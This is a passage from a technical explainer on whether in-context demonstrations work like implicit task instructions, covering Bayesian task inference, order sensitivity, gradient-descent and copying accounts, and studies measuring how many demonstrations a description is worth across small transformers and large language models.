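The distance is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to the capital task under the two prompts, multiplied by how much the tasks disagree about the query. For Egypt, the distance is zero whatever those probabilities are, because Cairo is both the capital and the largest city. For Canada, the second factor is 1, so the distance is the difference in probability. The capital task has a probability of 0.95 after the instruction and 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96 after one, two and three demonstrations, so the distances are 0.20, 0.05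 and 0.01.

So a Bayesian model gives the same output distribution for both prompts once each prompt identifies the task. Before that, the distributions differ, but only on queries for which the remaining candidate tasks give different answers. More demonstrations don't always bring the distributions closer. With five demonstrations, the distance for Canada rises again to 0.04, because the demonstrations leave almost no doubt about the task and the single instruction leaves more. A persistent gap between the two prompts could therefore come from a vague instruction, even if the hypothesis is correct.

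Here, "task" must cover everything that affects the answer's probabilities, including the answer format, which the instruction about capitals does not specify. The formula also assumes that the prompt affects the answer only through the task. In Xie and colleagues' version, the output can depend on the prompt even when the concept is known, so two prompts could lead to exactly the same inference about the task and still give different probabilities.

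Some tasks also take many more demonstrations to identify than others. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) study numerical prediction in which the examples follow one of several types of rule, such as a straight line or a particular family of curves. They prove that uncertainty about the type vanishes exponentially with the number of examples. Uncertainty about the rule's coefficients shrinks more slowly. An instruction such as "fit a straight line" could therefore be redundant after a few demonstrations, but it could not replace them, because it doesn't give the slope.

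### How quickly demonstrations settle the task

Tong and colleagues turn the sum of log-odds into a bound on the output probabilities themselves. Let M be the real model's probability for an answer and t* the intended task. If the instruction is one that training paired with t*, then for all sufficiently large N,

|M(y | prompt) − P(y | x, t*)| ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε.

The rate α depends on the rival task that is hardest to tell apart from t*. The prior, the query and a single instruction affect only β. The last term, ε, is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one, and more demonstrations don't remove it. The bound therefore describes what a nearly Bayesian model would do, but it doesn't show that any particular language model is nearly Bayesian. It also assumes that the set of tasks is finite, that every task occurs in training, and that demonstrations are drawn independently and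 can distinguish any two tasks. A task with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the prompt contains.

A low rate would explain why ambiguous demonstrations did worse in the earlier task about people and companies. In a similar test, the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B had to name the sport associated with a country. Going from two examples to eight raised its accuracy from 42% to 60% when the examples pointed to one rule, but lowered it from 27% to 20% when they fit several rules.

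A more controlled experiment compares small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with an exact Bayesian predictor. The task was addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 17. Some examples, such as 0 and 0 giving 0, fit all three operations. When a quarter of the examples distinguished between the operations, the exact predictor still assigned 7.5% of its posterior probability to the wrong operations after eight examples, while the trained networks had a task error of 45%. After 64 examples, the networks' error had fallen to 4.8% and the exact predictor's to about one in a hundred million. The networks improved with more examples, as the theory predicts, but much more slowly than the exact predictor.

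### Repeated and unfamiliar instructions

In this theory, repeating an instruction before every demonstration adds nothing beyond the first copy. If a template copies one sentence into 20 places, the other 19 copies are certain under every task given the first, so their likelihood ratios are 1 and the logarithms are 0. Twenty independently written paraphrases would each add a term, because each is a fresh draw from the instructions that go with the task.

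Tong and colleagues tested whether a small transformer can learn this distinction. The instructions were vectors instead of words, and every demonstration showed 0 and 0 giving 0, so only the instructions could identify the task. Each prompt had up to 64 instruction positions, filled with a varying number of distinct instructions and their copies. In one training set, all the instructions in a prompt were copies; in another, all were independent; and a third mixed the two. After training on the mixed set, instructions favouring subtraction moved the output further when more of them were distinct, but the total number of positions had no detectable effect. In networks trained only on copies, neither number had a significant effect.

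This result supports the theory in direction but not in size. The experiment measured how far the log-odds between two answers moved when the instructions favoured subtraction instead of addition. Each distinct instruction carried a log-likelihood ratio of 1.31, so exact inference would move this measure by about 2.6 per distinct instruction. The fitted slope was only 0.0003, so although the networks had learned which instructions count, those instructions barely changed their outputs.

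The theory is weaker for unfamiliar instructions. Tong and colleagues call an instruction supported for a task if training ever paired the two, and unsupported otherwise, however common its words are. The Indian English use of "revert" may be an example of an unsupported instruction. If P(I | t*) is zero, Bayes' rule, taken literally, makes the whole product zero, so no number of demonstrations can raise the probability of the intended task above zero.

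To avoid this, they treat each instruction as a point in the space of the model's token vectors. They draw a straight line from a supported instruction to the unsupported one and assume that the log-likelihood ratio extends smoothly along it to a finite value. The unfamiliar instruction then carries a fixed penalty, which enough demonstrations can outweigh at the same exponential rate as before. Training can't determine this penalty, because the training loss doesn't constrain predictions for prompts that never occur in the training data. Tong and colleagues show that a transformer's own internal scores could supply such an extension if those scores match the true ratios on familiar instructions. The result for unsupported instructions therefore depends on a property of the model that nobody has established for a large language model.

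If every demonstration comes with a different unsupported instruction, each one adds a new penalty. The model still converges on the intended task if the evidence grows faster than the penalties, but that isn't guaranteed. An arithmetic experiment on Qwen3-235B-A22B fits this pattern. The demonstrations showed three-digit sums with the wrong operator, either × throughout or a random choice of ×, / and −. As the number of demonstrations rose towards 50, the log-probabilities of the correct digits settled when the wrong symbol was consistent but kept jumping when it varied. The test is only suggestive, because nobody outside the company that trained the model knows which symbols and tasks the training data paired.

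### Do the terms add up in a real model?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted an additive formula to the probabilities of a full-sized language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it whether it would say various statements, and gave it up to 128 demonstrations in which the answers matched a persona it doesn't normally adopt, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards a behaviour. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

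log-odds = b + a·m + γNˢ,

where b is the prior log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of demonstrations, and a, γ and s are constants fitted to the data.

The formula predicted the model's average probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98 across five personas. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point, N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/s), which is the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes more probable than not. The predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at r = 0.97. Stronger steering towards the persona reduced the number of demonstrations needed, as expected if the two effects add.

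The exponent s is less than 1, so each further demonstration counts for less than the one before. In the simple theory, by contrast, independent demonstrations contribute equally on average. In the example with the 20-to-1 instruction, if the first demonstration still favoured A by 3 to 1 but s were 0.5, the crossover would come at the eighth demonstration instead of the third.

This is good evidence that influences on a model can add in log-odds, but weaker evidence about instructions, because the constant term came from a steering vector and not from a sentence describing the persona. A written instruction could change how the model interprets the demonstrations, and then their effects would not simply add. The formula also describes averages over many questions, within a limited range of steering strengths. In one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

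### The order of the examples

Shuffling the demonstrations changes the outputs of real models. This means the models don't exactly add up independent evidence from each demonstration, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, built a formal test on a related requirement, the martingale property. For data whose order carries no information, it states that

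P(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁ … zₙ) = P(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁ … zₙ) for every k.

For example, after 50 coin tosses, the model's probability of heads on toss 51 must equal its probability of heads on toss 100, averaged over the tosses it generates in between. Those generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so the model's predictions shouldn't drift.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. With 50 observed coin tosses and 25 generated ones, most models behaved like a Bayesian reference, though GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more frequent with 100 generated tosses. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

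If the order of the demonstrations changes the model's output distribution, no instruction can match every order exactly. For example, if two orders of the same demonstrations give distributions 0.2 apart in total variation, any instruction's distribution must be at least 0.1 away from one of them. A test of the implicit-instruction hypothesis can therefore only check whether the instruction's distribution falls within the spread of the different orders.

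Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models aren't exactly Bayesian and measure how far they deviate. They gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 random symbols and, after mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution, compared the next-symbol probabilities with the exact Bayesian ones. With two possible symbols, the KL divergence was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-weight one. With four, it was 0.039 and 0.022. When the 7-billion-weight model had to continue pairs of numbers related by a noisy linear rule, the divergence was much larger, at 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100.

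This reply is more convincing about prediction than about equivalence. Chlon and colleagues prove that the mean squared total variation between a model's predictions under two random orders is at most twice the average KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction, measured in nats. A divergence of 0.020 bits is 0.014 nats, which still allows typical differences of up to 0.17 between orders. A model can therefore predict almost as well as the Bayesian ideal while its answers shift noticeably when the prompt is reordered.

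Two later studies qualify Falck and colleagues' conclusion in other ways. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models can compute exact posteriors and, by running code, approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. Both studies concern beliefs about answers or hypotheses, and neither compares demonstrations with an instruction. But Filbry and colleagues' result suggests that a reasoning model could come much closer to the theory than the models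 Falck and colleagues tested.

### Gradient descent instead of task inference

On a rival account, the model fits a new rule to the demonstrations as it reads them, rather than looking up a task it already knows. Suppose the rule is y = w·x with unknown w. Ordinary training by gradient descent would start from w = 0 and move w in the direction that lowers the squared error ½Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² fastest. One step gives w = ηΣyᵢxᵢ, where η is the step size. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum is 10, so a step size of 0.2 gives w = 2, the correct value.

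A simplified attention layer can compute the same sum, because it multiplies the query by each xᵢ and uses the products as weights when adding up the yᵢ. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies how networks learn to do this. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that each attention layer performs one such step in linear problems of this kind.

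On this account, demonstrations and instructions work quite differently, because a demonstration contributes an error to reduce, while an instruction has no input and output to fit. An instruction can therefore at most change the starting point or how the steps work. A prompt with demonstrations and a prompt with an instruction might lead to the same probabilities, but there is no reason to expect this before the demonstrations have determined the rule.

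Huang and Ge (2025), in *Task Descriptors Help Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, analyze a case where a description changes how the network uses the demonstrations. The description gives the average of the inputs, μ, but no information about w. In the limit of many examples, a trained one-layer network subtracts μ from each input before weighting the outputs, and its error goes to zero. Without the description it can't do this, because the correction it needs differs from task to task while its weights are fixed. *Provable Benefits of Task-Specific Prompts for In-context Learning* (2025) finds a similar result when the prompt consists of trained vectors instead of words, with the prompt accounting for the mean and the demonstrations for the variance.

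Huang and Ge's result is a problem for the additive theory. The outputs in their problem have no noise, so an ideal Bayesian that had the demonstrations would learn nothing more about w from μ, and the description's term in the log-odds would be zero. The description helps only because a one-layer network is a limited learner. So an instruction might improve a real model's output without being evidence about which task is meant, and adding demonstrations, however many, might not have quite the same effect.

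It is doubtful that large language models learn by gradient descent in this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on natural text. The two changed the output distribution differently and responded differently to the order of the demonstrations. Shen and colleagues leave the equivalence open as a hypothesis, and the clearest results supporting it come from small networks trained on linear problems. The gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts don't always conflict, however. For linear rules with bell-curve priors and noise, gradient descent with a suitable penalty on large weights arrives at the Bayesian average, so we couldn't distinguish the two accounts from the outputs alone.

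### Copying from the prompt

The simplest alternative to task inference is copying. Huang and Ge credit Olsson and colleagues (2022) with the proposal that two-layer transformers can form induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it, so it continues A, B, A, B, A with B. If demonstrations worked only this way, they would favour answers already in the prompt, most of all for queries that resemble an earlier input. An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" contains no answers to copy, so its effects would match those of demonstrations only by coincidence.

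Strict copying can't explain the capitals example, since "Cairo" appears nowhere in the demonstrations. It is more plausible in classification, where the prompt contains every label. But a mechanism that only reproduced the frequencies in the prompt would give zero probability to labels it hadn't yet seen. Chlon and colleagues found instead that after a single symbol in a sequence, the model's probabilities, averaged over orderings, left as much as 0.68 for symbols that had not appeared. The probabilities were also closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequencies, especially in short sequences. Copying heads could still help collect evidence, so finding them in a model wouldn't by itself refute the Bayesian account.

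## How many demonstrations is an instruction worth?

In the Bayesian account, an instruction and each demonstration all add to the log-odds of a task, so one can calculate how many demonstrations an instruction is worth. An instruction that favours a task by 20 to 1 is worth about 2.7 demonstrations that each favour it by 3 to 1 (ln 20 / ln 3). Nobody knows these ratios for a real prompt, but one can measure a model's error with an instruction, then count how many demonstrations it takes to reach the same error without the instruction.

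### Reading the rate off a learning curve

This kind of comparison began with fine-tuning. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million weights, to classify texts. One version had a new, untrained output layer. The other turned each input into a fill-in-the-blank question and read the class from the model's probabilities for words such as "Yes" and "No". They plotted each version's accuracy against the number of training examples. The horizontal gap between the two curves at a given accuracy is the number of examples that the prompt saves.

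Averaged over the range of accuracies that both versions reached, the prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It was worth 282 examples on RTE, a small dataset for nearly the same task. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the figure was −424, meaning the prompt hurt performance.

Not all of this value came from describing the task. As a control, Le Scao and Rush replaced the answer words with random first names, so the model had to learn in training what each name meant. The prompt was still worth about 3,350 examples on MNLI, but nearly all of its benefit disappeared on CB, a dataset of only 250 examples. Every example in this study changed the model's weights, so the figures don't apply to demonstrations in a prompt.

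Nguyen, Jiang and Kong apply the same idea to in-context learning in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (they use "description" for any information about the task that isn't a demonstration). Let R_base(t) be a model's expected error after t demonstrations alone, and R_desc(n) its error after n demonstrations and a description. Find the smallest t at which R_base(t) = R_desc(n). The description's predictive effective sample size is then

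ESSₙ = t − n.

If the description plus 4 demonstrations does as well as 14 demonstrations alone, its effective sample size is 10.

Suppose the task is to guess the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60, and each demonstration is a number drawn from it. The average of t numbers has a typical error of 60/√t, which is 60 after one number, 30 after four and 10 after 36. A description that gives the mean as about 510, with a typical error of 10, is therefore worth 36 demonstrations.

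An exchange rate of this kind is evidence only about equal accuracy, because it compares errors, and equally accurate guesses can still lead to different outputs. In this example, the guess from the description and the guess from the 36 numbers are each off by about 10. Their errors are independent, so the two guesses typically lie about 14 apart. With that gap, even an ideal predictor's distributions for the next number would differ by about 0.09 in total variation.

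### What a reliable description is worth

Nguyen and colleagues characterise a description by two properties. Its *specificity* is how little uncertainty it leaves about the task, provided it is about the right task. A step-by-step workflow is more specific than "Write this report as an accountant", which leaves most things open. Its *reliability*, p, is the probability that it is about the right task, since an instruction may be outdated or meant for another job. A slightly inaccurate description of the right task counts as relevant but less specific.

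Both properties are hard to measure in an ordinary sentence, so the theory uses linear regression, where they have exact values. A task is a list w of d unknown coefficients. A demonstration is a random input x with the output y = w·x plus noise of variance 1. Without a description, each coefficient follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ₀². A relevant description supplies a list of guesses m, and each true coefficient varies around its guess with variance τ². Specificity is the precision c = 1/τ², so a description whose guesses are typically off by 0.1 has c = 100.

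With a fully reliable description and no demonstrations, the best prediction uses m as it stands. Its expected squared error is d/c, because each of the d coefficients contributes 1/c. If almost nothing is known about the task beforehand, the error after t demonstrations alone is d/(t − d − 1), for t above d + 1. Setting the two equal gives

t = c + d + 1.

With five coefficients and c = 100, the error with the description is 0.05, and it takes 106 demonstrations to match it.

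The extra d + 1 demonstrations are needed because the inputs are random and cover some directions less well than others. If every demonstration were equally informative about every direction, the error would be d/t and the description would be worth exactly c demonstrations. This unevenness matters less as demonstrations accumulate. Each demonstration adds a precision of 1 per direction on average, and the description adds c − 1/τ₀², where 1/τ₀² is the precision already in the prior. With τ₀² = 10, the description is worth 103 demonstrations after the first 100 and 99.9 in the limit.

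So this very precise description keeps nearly all of its value, counted in demonstrations, even when there are already many. A vaguer description loses most of its value. With a precision of 1, a reliable description of all five coefficients is worth 5.9 demonstrations at the start and only 1.0 after 100. Even the precise description reduces the error by less as demonstrations are added, because the 200th demonstration improves a prediction much less than the tenth.

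### A ten per cent chance of being wrong

Now suppose the description has a 10% chance of being about the wrong task. Without demonstrations, nothing in the prompt shows whether it is relevant, so the best predictor hedges by shrinking the guess from m to 0.9m. Its error is

[(1 − p²)τ₀² + p²τ²] × d.

For p = 0.9 and the same five coefficients, this is (1.9 + 0.008) × 5, or about 9.5, compared with 0.05 for the reliable description and 50 for no information. Nearly all of the error comes from the term that doesn't contain τ, so making the description more specific hardly helps. The description is now worth 4.7 demonstrations instead of 106. Raising the precision from 1 to 100 multiplies a reliable description's value by about 18, but raises this one's value only from 4.1 to 4.7 demonstrations.

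The size of the drop depends on the number of coefficients, d. When little is known beforehand, the ceiling is about p²d, because each early demonstration determines the coefficients along only one direction, and most of the error comes from the remaining directions. With 50 coefficients, the same 10% doubt cuts the description's value from 151 demonstrations to 41. The figure of 4.7 is specific to the example, but some ceiling always exists if the description might be irrelevant.

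Demonstrations can raise the value above the ceiling because they are evidence about the description. If the guess fits the first several examples closely, the predictor can start to give it more weight. In the example, the value is still 4.6 after three demonstrations, then rises to 6.7 after five, 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after 100. A vague but reliable description with a precision of about 0.52 is also worth 4.7 at the start, but its value falls to 0.45. With no demonstrations, you couldn't tell the two descriptions apart by their errors.

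A reliable description that covers only part of the task can also become more valuable as demonstrations are added. Suppose it gives three of the five coefficients with precision 100 and leaves the other two open. At first, the open coefficients account for almost all of the error, and about three demonstrations without the description would do as well. Once demonstrations have determined the open coefficients, the precise information about the other three matters more.

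| Description (five coefficients) | Value with no demonstrations | Value after 100 | Value in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, precision 100 | 106 | 103 | 99.9 |
| 10% chance of irrelevance, precision 100 | 4.7 | 83.5 | 89.9 |
| Reliable, precision 100 for three coefficients only | 3.2 | 44.0 | 59.9 |
| Reliable, precision about 0.52 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

Ordinary instructions are often partial in this sense. The one about capital cities leaves the answer format open, so it should be worth more alongside a few demonstrations. This expectation rests on an analogy with the regression result, which requires the description to be quite precise about the part it covers. With a precision of 1 instead of 100, the value of the three-coefficient description falls from 2.9 to 0.5.

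### Small trained transformers

These are the values for an ideal Bayesian predictor. To test whether a network could learn to match them, Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the regression problem. Half of the training prompts included a special token that carried the guess m. The networks were not given the values of c or p, so they had to learn from the training data how precise and how reliable descriptions tended to be.

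When descriptions were as reliable in testing as in training, they were worth nearly as many demonstrations to the networks as to the ideal Bayesian predictor. With five coefficients and no demonstrations, the networks fell furthest short on fully reliable descriptions of precision 10, which were worth 14.3 demonstrations to the networks and 16.1 to the Bayesian predictor. With ten coefficients, the figures were 17.8 and 20.8. Networks trained on partial descriptions also reproduced the predicted rise in a description's worth, from 3.3 demonstrations when the prompt contained none to 5.6 when it contained ten.

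The weight the networks gave a description depended on how often descriptions had been right in training. After training with 90% reliability, they gave the description a weight of about 0.88 even when every test description was relevant, and gained only 60% of its potential value. Training only on relevant descriptions and then testing with some irrelevant ones did little harm before any demonstrations were given. But networks trained this way kept relying on irrelevant descriptions when the demonstrations contradicted them. When one test description in ten was irrelevant, adding the description increased their average error from the sixth demonstration onwards.

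This suggests that the same instruction could be worth a different number of demonstrations in two language models if instructions were accurate more often in one model's training data. The experiment doesn't test that, since nobody knows how often instructions were accurate in a large model's training data.

### Six language models

For pretrained language models, Nguyen and colleagues used the simpler task of guessing a mean. The prompt listed a few whole numbers from a bell curve with a stated standard deviation of 60 and asked for the next one. A one-sentence description gave the distribution from which the mean itself was drawn, such as a bell curve centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 30. Dividing 60² by 30² gives c = 4, so this description specifies the mean as precisely as four of the numbers do. If the description gives a standard deviation of 10 instead, c = 36.

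The ideal prediction from a guess m and n numbers with average ȳ is

(c·m + n·ȳ) / (c + n).

If the two numbers are 548 and 431, their average is 489.5. With m = 510, the best prediction is about 503 when c = 4 and 509 when c = 36, so a model that ignores the stated precision can't get both right.

Six models worked on the same 200 tasks. Five ran both with and without reasoning, and Claude Haiku 5.5 ran only with it. The table gives results for the more specific description. The description's value is the median over prompts with one, two and four numbers, and the error is the root-mean-square distance from the true mean when the prompt has four numbers.

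| Predictor | Value without reasoning | Value with reasoning | Error without reasoning | Error with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reference | 34.6 | 34.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 18.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 18.1 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | undefined | 26.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | undefined | 23.7 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 10.1 |

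Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the description's value. The prompt contained the same information with or without reasoning, so the models must have combined the description badly with the numbers. In a larger run on 2,000 tasks, six open models without reasoning gave the description too little weight. After four numbers, the ideal weight on a description with c = 36 is 0.90, but the models' weights ranged from 0.18 to 0.44. Earlier work on stated coin biases also found that models let observed examples outweigh a stated fact.

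With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6, Gemma and Qwen predicted nearly as well as the reference at every number of demonstrations, which fits the results of Filbry and colleagues. Qwen's value is undefined because its error without the description stopped falling after about 32 numbers and never reached the error it achieved with the description. The same happened to gpt-oss-20b, which made arithmetic mistakes when averaging long lists. Even with reasoning, Haiku's error was 27.0 when it had only one number to combine with the description, compared with 9.5 for the reference.

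A model could do well without using the stated precision, because a more specific description also contains a more accurate guess. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues kept the accurate guesses but gave their standard deviation as 30 instead of 10. Someone who believes the stated figure will rely too little on the guess, so the reference's value falls from 34.6 to 13.7. With reasoning, the values for Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma fell to between 11 and 14, so these models were using the stated precision. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's value barely changed, from 2.7 to 2.5.

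### Telling the model that the description may be wrong

Three of the models were also tested with descriptions that were not fully reliable. The prompt now included a warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the mean was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. Each task appeared once with a relevant description and once with an irrelevant one. The result was a weighted average of the two errors, with a weight of 90% for the relevant description and 10% for the irrelevant one.

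The warning cuts the reference's value from 34.6 to 5.0. Most of the remaining value depends on checking the description against the numbers, because a predictor that keeps its trust in the description at 90% regardless of the numbers gets only 0.3. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 reached 5.0, GPT-6 Sol 4.8 and Haiku 3.2, so all three must have relied less on descriptions that didn't match the numbers. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol reached only about 1.

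This ability depended on how complete the warning was. In another version, the warning said only that there was a 50% chance of error and that the mean would then be unknown. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each model's trust changed with the evidence, on a scale where 1 is the ideal response and 0 is no response. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.01, Haiku 0.22 and Opus 4.6 0.30. Once the prompt also gave the range of possible means, all three scored at least 0.96. The incomplete warning doesn't determine a single correct answer, because one can't judge how well the numbers fit an unspecified alternative. But real instructions don't come with a distribution over what else might be true, so the higher scores probably overstate how well the models would do in ordinary use.

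### Descriptions in ordinary words

Most of these prompts look more like statistics exercises than instructions, so Nguyen and colleagues added a test with descriptions in words. Each message has six yes-or-no properties, such as whether it requests a payment or concerns travel. Each of the 60 possible rules requires two particular properties to be present or absent, and sends a message to folder A if both requirements are met. The demonstrations are sorted messages, and the model has to give the probability that each of four new messages goes to folder A.

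A broad note names one property that the rule uses, which leaves 20 possible rules. Before any demonstrations, this note is worth nothing because it doesn't change the best probabilities. For any message, exactly a quarter of the 20 rules choose folder A, the same share as among all 60. The note is worth 1.4 demonstrations after two demonstrations and 1.8 after four. A specific note leaves two rules, and it is worth 3.7 demonstrations before any are given, 11.4 after two and 14.8 after four. So a description can gain value from demonstrations here too, where the rules are in words.

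With reasoning, the specific note after two sorted messages had an effective sample size of 9.9 for Haiku and 9.5 for GPT-6 Sol, both fairly close to the reference's 11.4. GPT-6 Sol without reasoning had a higher value, 13.5, but its squared error with the note was 0.130, compared with 0.027 for the reference. Its value was high because it learned so slowly from demonstrations alone that even a modest improvement from the note was worth many of them. A high effective sample size can therefore result from a good instruction or from a model that learns poorly from examples, so the error needs to be considered as well.

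Less exact wording about probabilities changed the results a lot. With reasoning enabled, Haiku handled "an earlier estimate" with a "standard error" almost perfectly whenever it reasoned. When the prompt instead said the mean was "about" some value, "give or take" an amount, 71% of the replies that included reasoning repeated that value. Some of those replies may be defensible, because "give or take" doesn't specify a distribution. But people usually write this way, and Haiku's close agreement with the Bayesian reference doesn't extend to this wording.

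### Practical tasks

People usually already have an instruction and want to know whether adding demonstrations is worth the effort. If the instruction leaves little uncertainty about the task, the Bayesian account predicts that demonstrations will help only a little. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested a similar case in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, using 85 tasks in Google Slides. They gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 a description of the task, either alone or with a record of the clicks and keystrokes that accomplish it.

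Forty-three tasks had vague descriptions, such as a request to make a slide look more professional. The agent succeeded on 76.7% of these without a demonstration. A plain list of actions raised this to 86.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Grouping the same actions under headings such as "Open text box tool" raised it to 90.7%. Six tasks that had failed without a demonstration now succeeded, and no task went from success to failure. On the other 42 tasks, which had precise descriptions, the success rate was between 85.7% and 88.1% with or without demonstrations, whatever their format.

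This agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of precision, because the vague and precise descriptions belonged to different tasks. A stronger test would describe each task both ways. Although the average for the precise tasks was flat, in three of them the demonstrations showed the agent how to do something it couldn't work out alone. In two others, the agent succeeded from the description but failed with every kind of demonstration, because the recorded coordinates or colours didn't match what the task required. These demonstrations were recordings of a procedure for the task at hand rather than solved cases of other inputs, so they could help by supplying a method as well as identifying the task.

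Results are similar for models that take both images and text. On *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from a few examples, demonstrations improved instruction-tuned models only marginally and sometimes made them slightly worse. Going from four examples to eight brought no consistent gain. Models without instruction tuning benefited most. When demonstrations add little, the reason may therefore be what the model learned in post-training as well as how clear the instruction is.

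### Instructions in the training data

An instruction can also replace examples during training, although the mechanism differs because training changes the model's weights. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the text of short computer programs, then asked them for the programs' outputs without showing the code again. With Qwen3-14B, training on one program's code was about as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples of its behaviour.

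That rate holds only if the model first trains on other programs together with examples of what they do. Without this first stage, training on the code alone achieved little. The models that learned from worked examples also went through it, so the comparison is fair, but the whole process takes more training data than one instruction. Even after both stages, Qwen3-14B ran the new programs correctly only 37% of the time on average, and all the models did better when the instruction was in the prompt.

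Cook and colleagues also found a case where the two kinds of training data complemented each other. They trained GPT-4o on examples of new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. Most of the examples used the same few shifts, and the model did worse on the others. Training on code for the ciphers made it more consistent across shifts, and training on both the code and the examples gave the best results.

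## How closely do the output probabilities match when demonstrations replace a statement?

Some studies compare each prompt's output distribution with a correct one, such as the true odds of a coin. Others compare prompts with and without demonstrations. These studies come closest to comparing demonstrations with a matching instruction, but they don't make that comparison directly.

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so knowing how far each prompt's output distribution is from a third distribution limits how far apart the two can be. If a model's output distribution is 0.5 from the true distribution with the instruction and 0.1 from it with the demonstrations, the two output distributions are between 0.4 and 0.6 apart. If both are 0.1 from the true distribution, they are at most 0.2 apart. These bounds don't hold for KL divergence, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

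### A coin's bias, stated or shown

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) uses a biased coin because the correct probabilities are easy to work out. A prompt can state the bias, as in "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time", or show it in a list of past flips. Either way, it ends with an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". The researchers renormalised the model's probabilities over "heads" and "tails" and computed the total variation distance from the coin's true odds. With two outcomes, this is the absolute difference between the model's probability of heads and the true one. They averaged over 50 wordings of the unfinished sentence and mostly used open models with between two and eight billion weights.

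Stating a coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on base models. Whatever percentage the prompt gave, they generally put 60–80% on heads, in line with their existing bias towards heads. A small distance between the model's probability and the true one can therefore mislead. A model that always puts 70% on heads has a distance of 0 for a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time, but 0.5 for one that does so 20% of the time. Post-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%, which is easier because the model only has to name the one possible side. In Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, the larger models used the stated bias no better than the smaller ones.

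Showing flips worked much better. Three flips brought both Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained version noticeably closer to the true odds, and more flips brought them closer still. Some error remained even after 100 flips, but part of it was unavoidable. With a 20% coin, an ideal predictor that started by treating every possible bias as equally likely would still be off by 0.12 on average after three flips and by 0.03 after 100.

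This is the reverse of what the information in the prompts would suggest. The statement gives the bias exactly, so no finite number of flips should match it, yet it apparently helped the base models less than three flips did. The two prompts therefore can't have had similar effects. With a 20% coin, the statement left base models 0.4 to 0.6 from the truth, so if the flips brought a model within 0.1, its outputs under the two prompts would be at least 0.3 apart.

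However, the model may have registered the stated bias without using it in its next-token probabilities. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) also stated a coin's bias, but measured the model's output in three ways. The next-token probabilities were far from the stated bias, as in the coin study. The model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or gave the percentages directly.

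Demonstrations may have an advantage with coin flips that has little to do with inferring the task. A list of flips is a pattern, and base models learn to continue patterns in training. A model could do well just by reproducing the frequencies in the list, whereas it has to convert a stated percentage into a probability for the next word. The coin is therefore a harder case for the hypothesis than the capitals task, where an instruction only has to make one answer likely, not give it an exact probability.

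The advantage of post-training also seems to depend on the task. Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with dice, using sentences about how often a die lands on a certain number. This time, base models generally used the stated figure better than post-trained models. Showing past rolls helped both kinds of model, but base models more.

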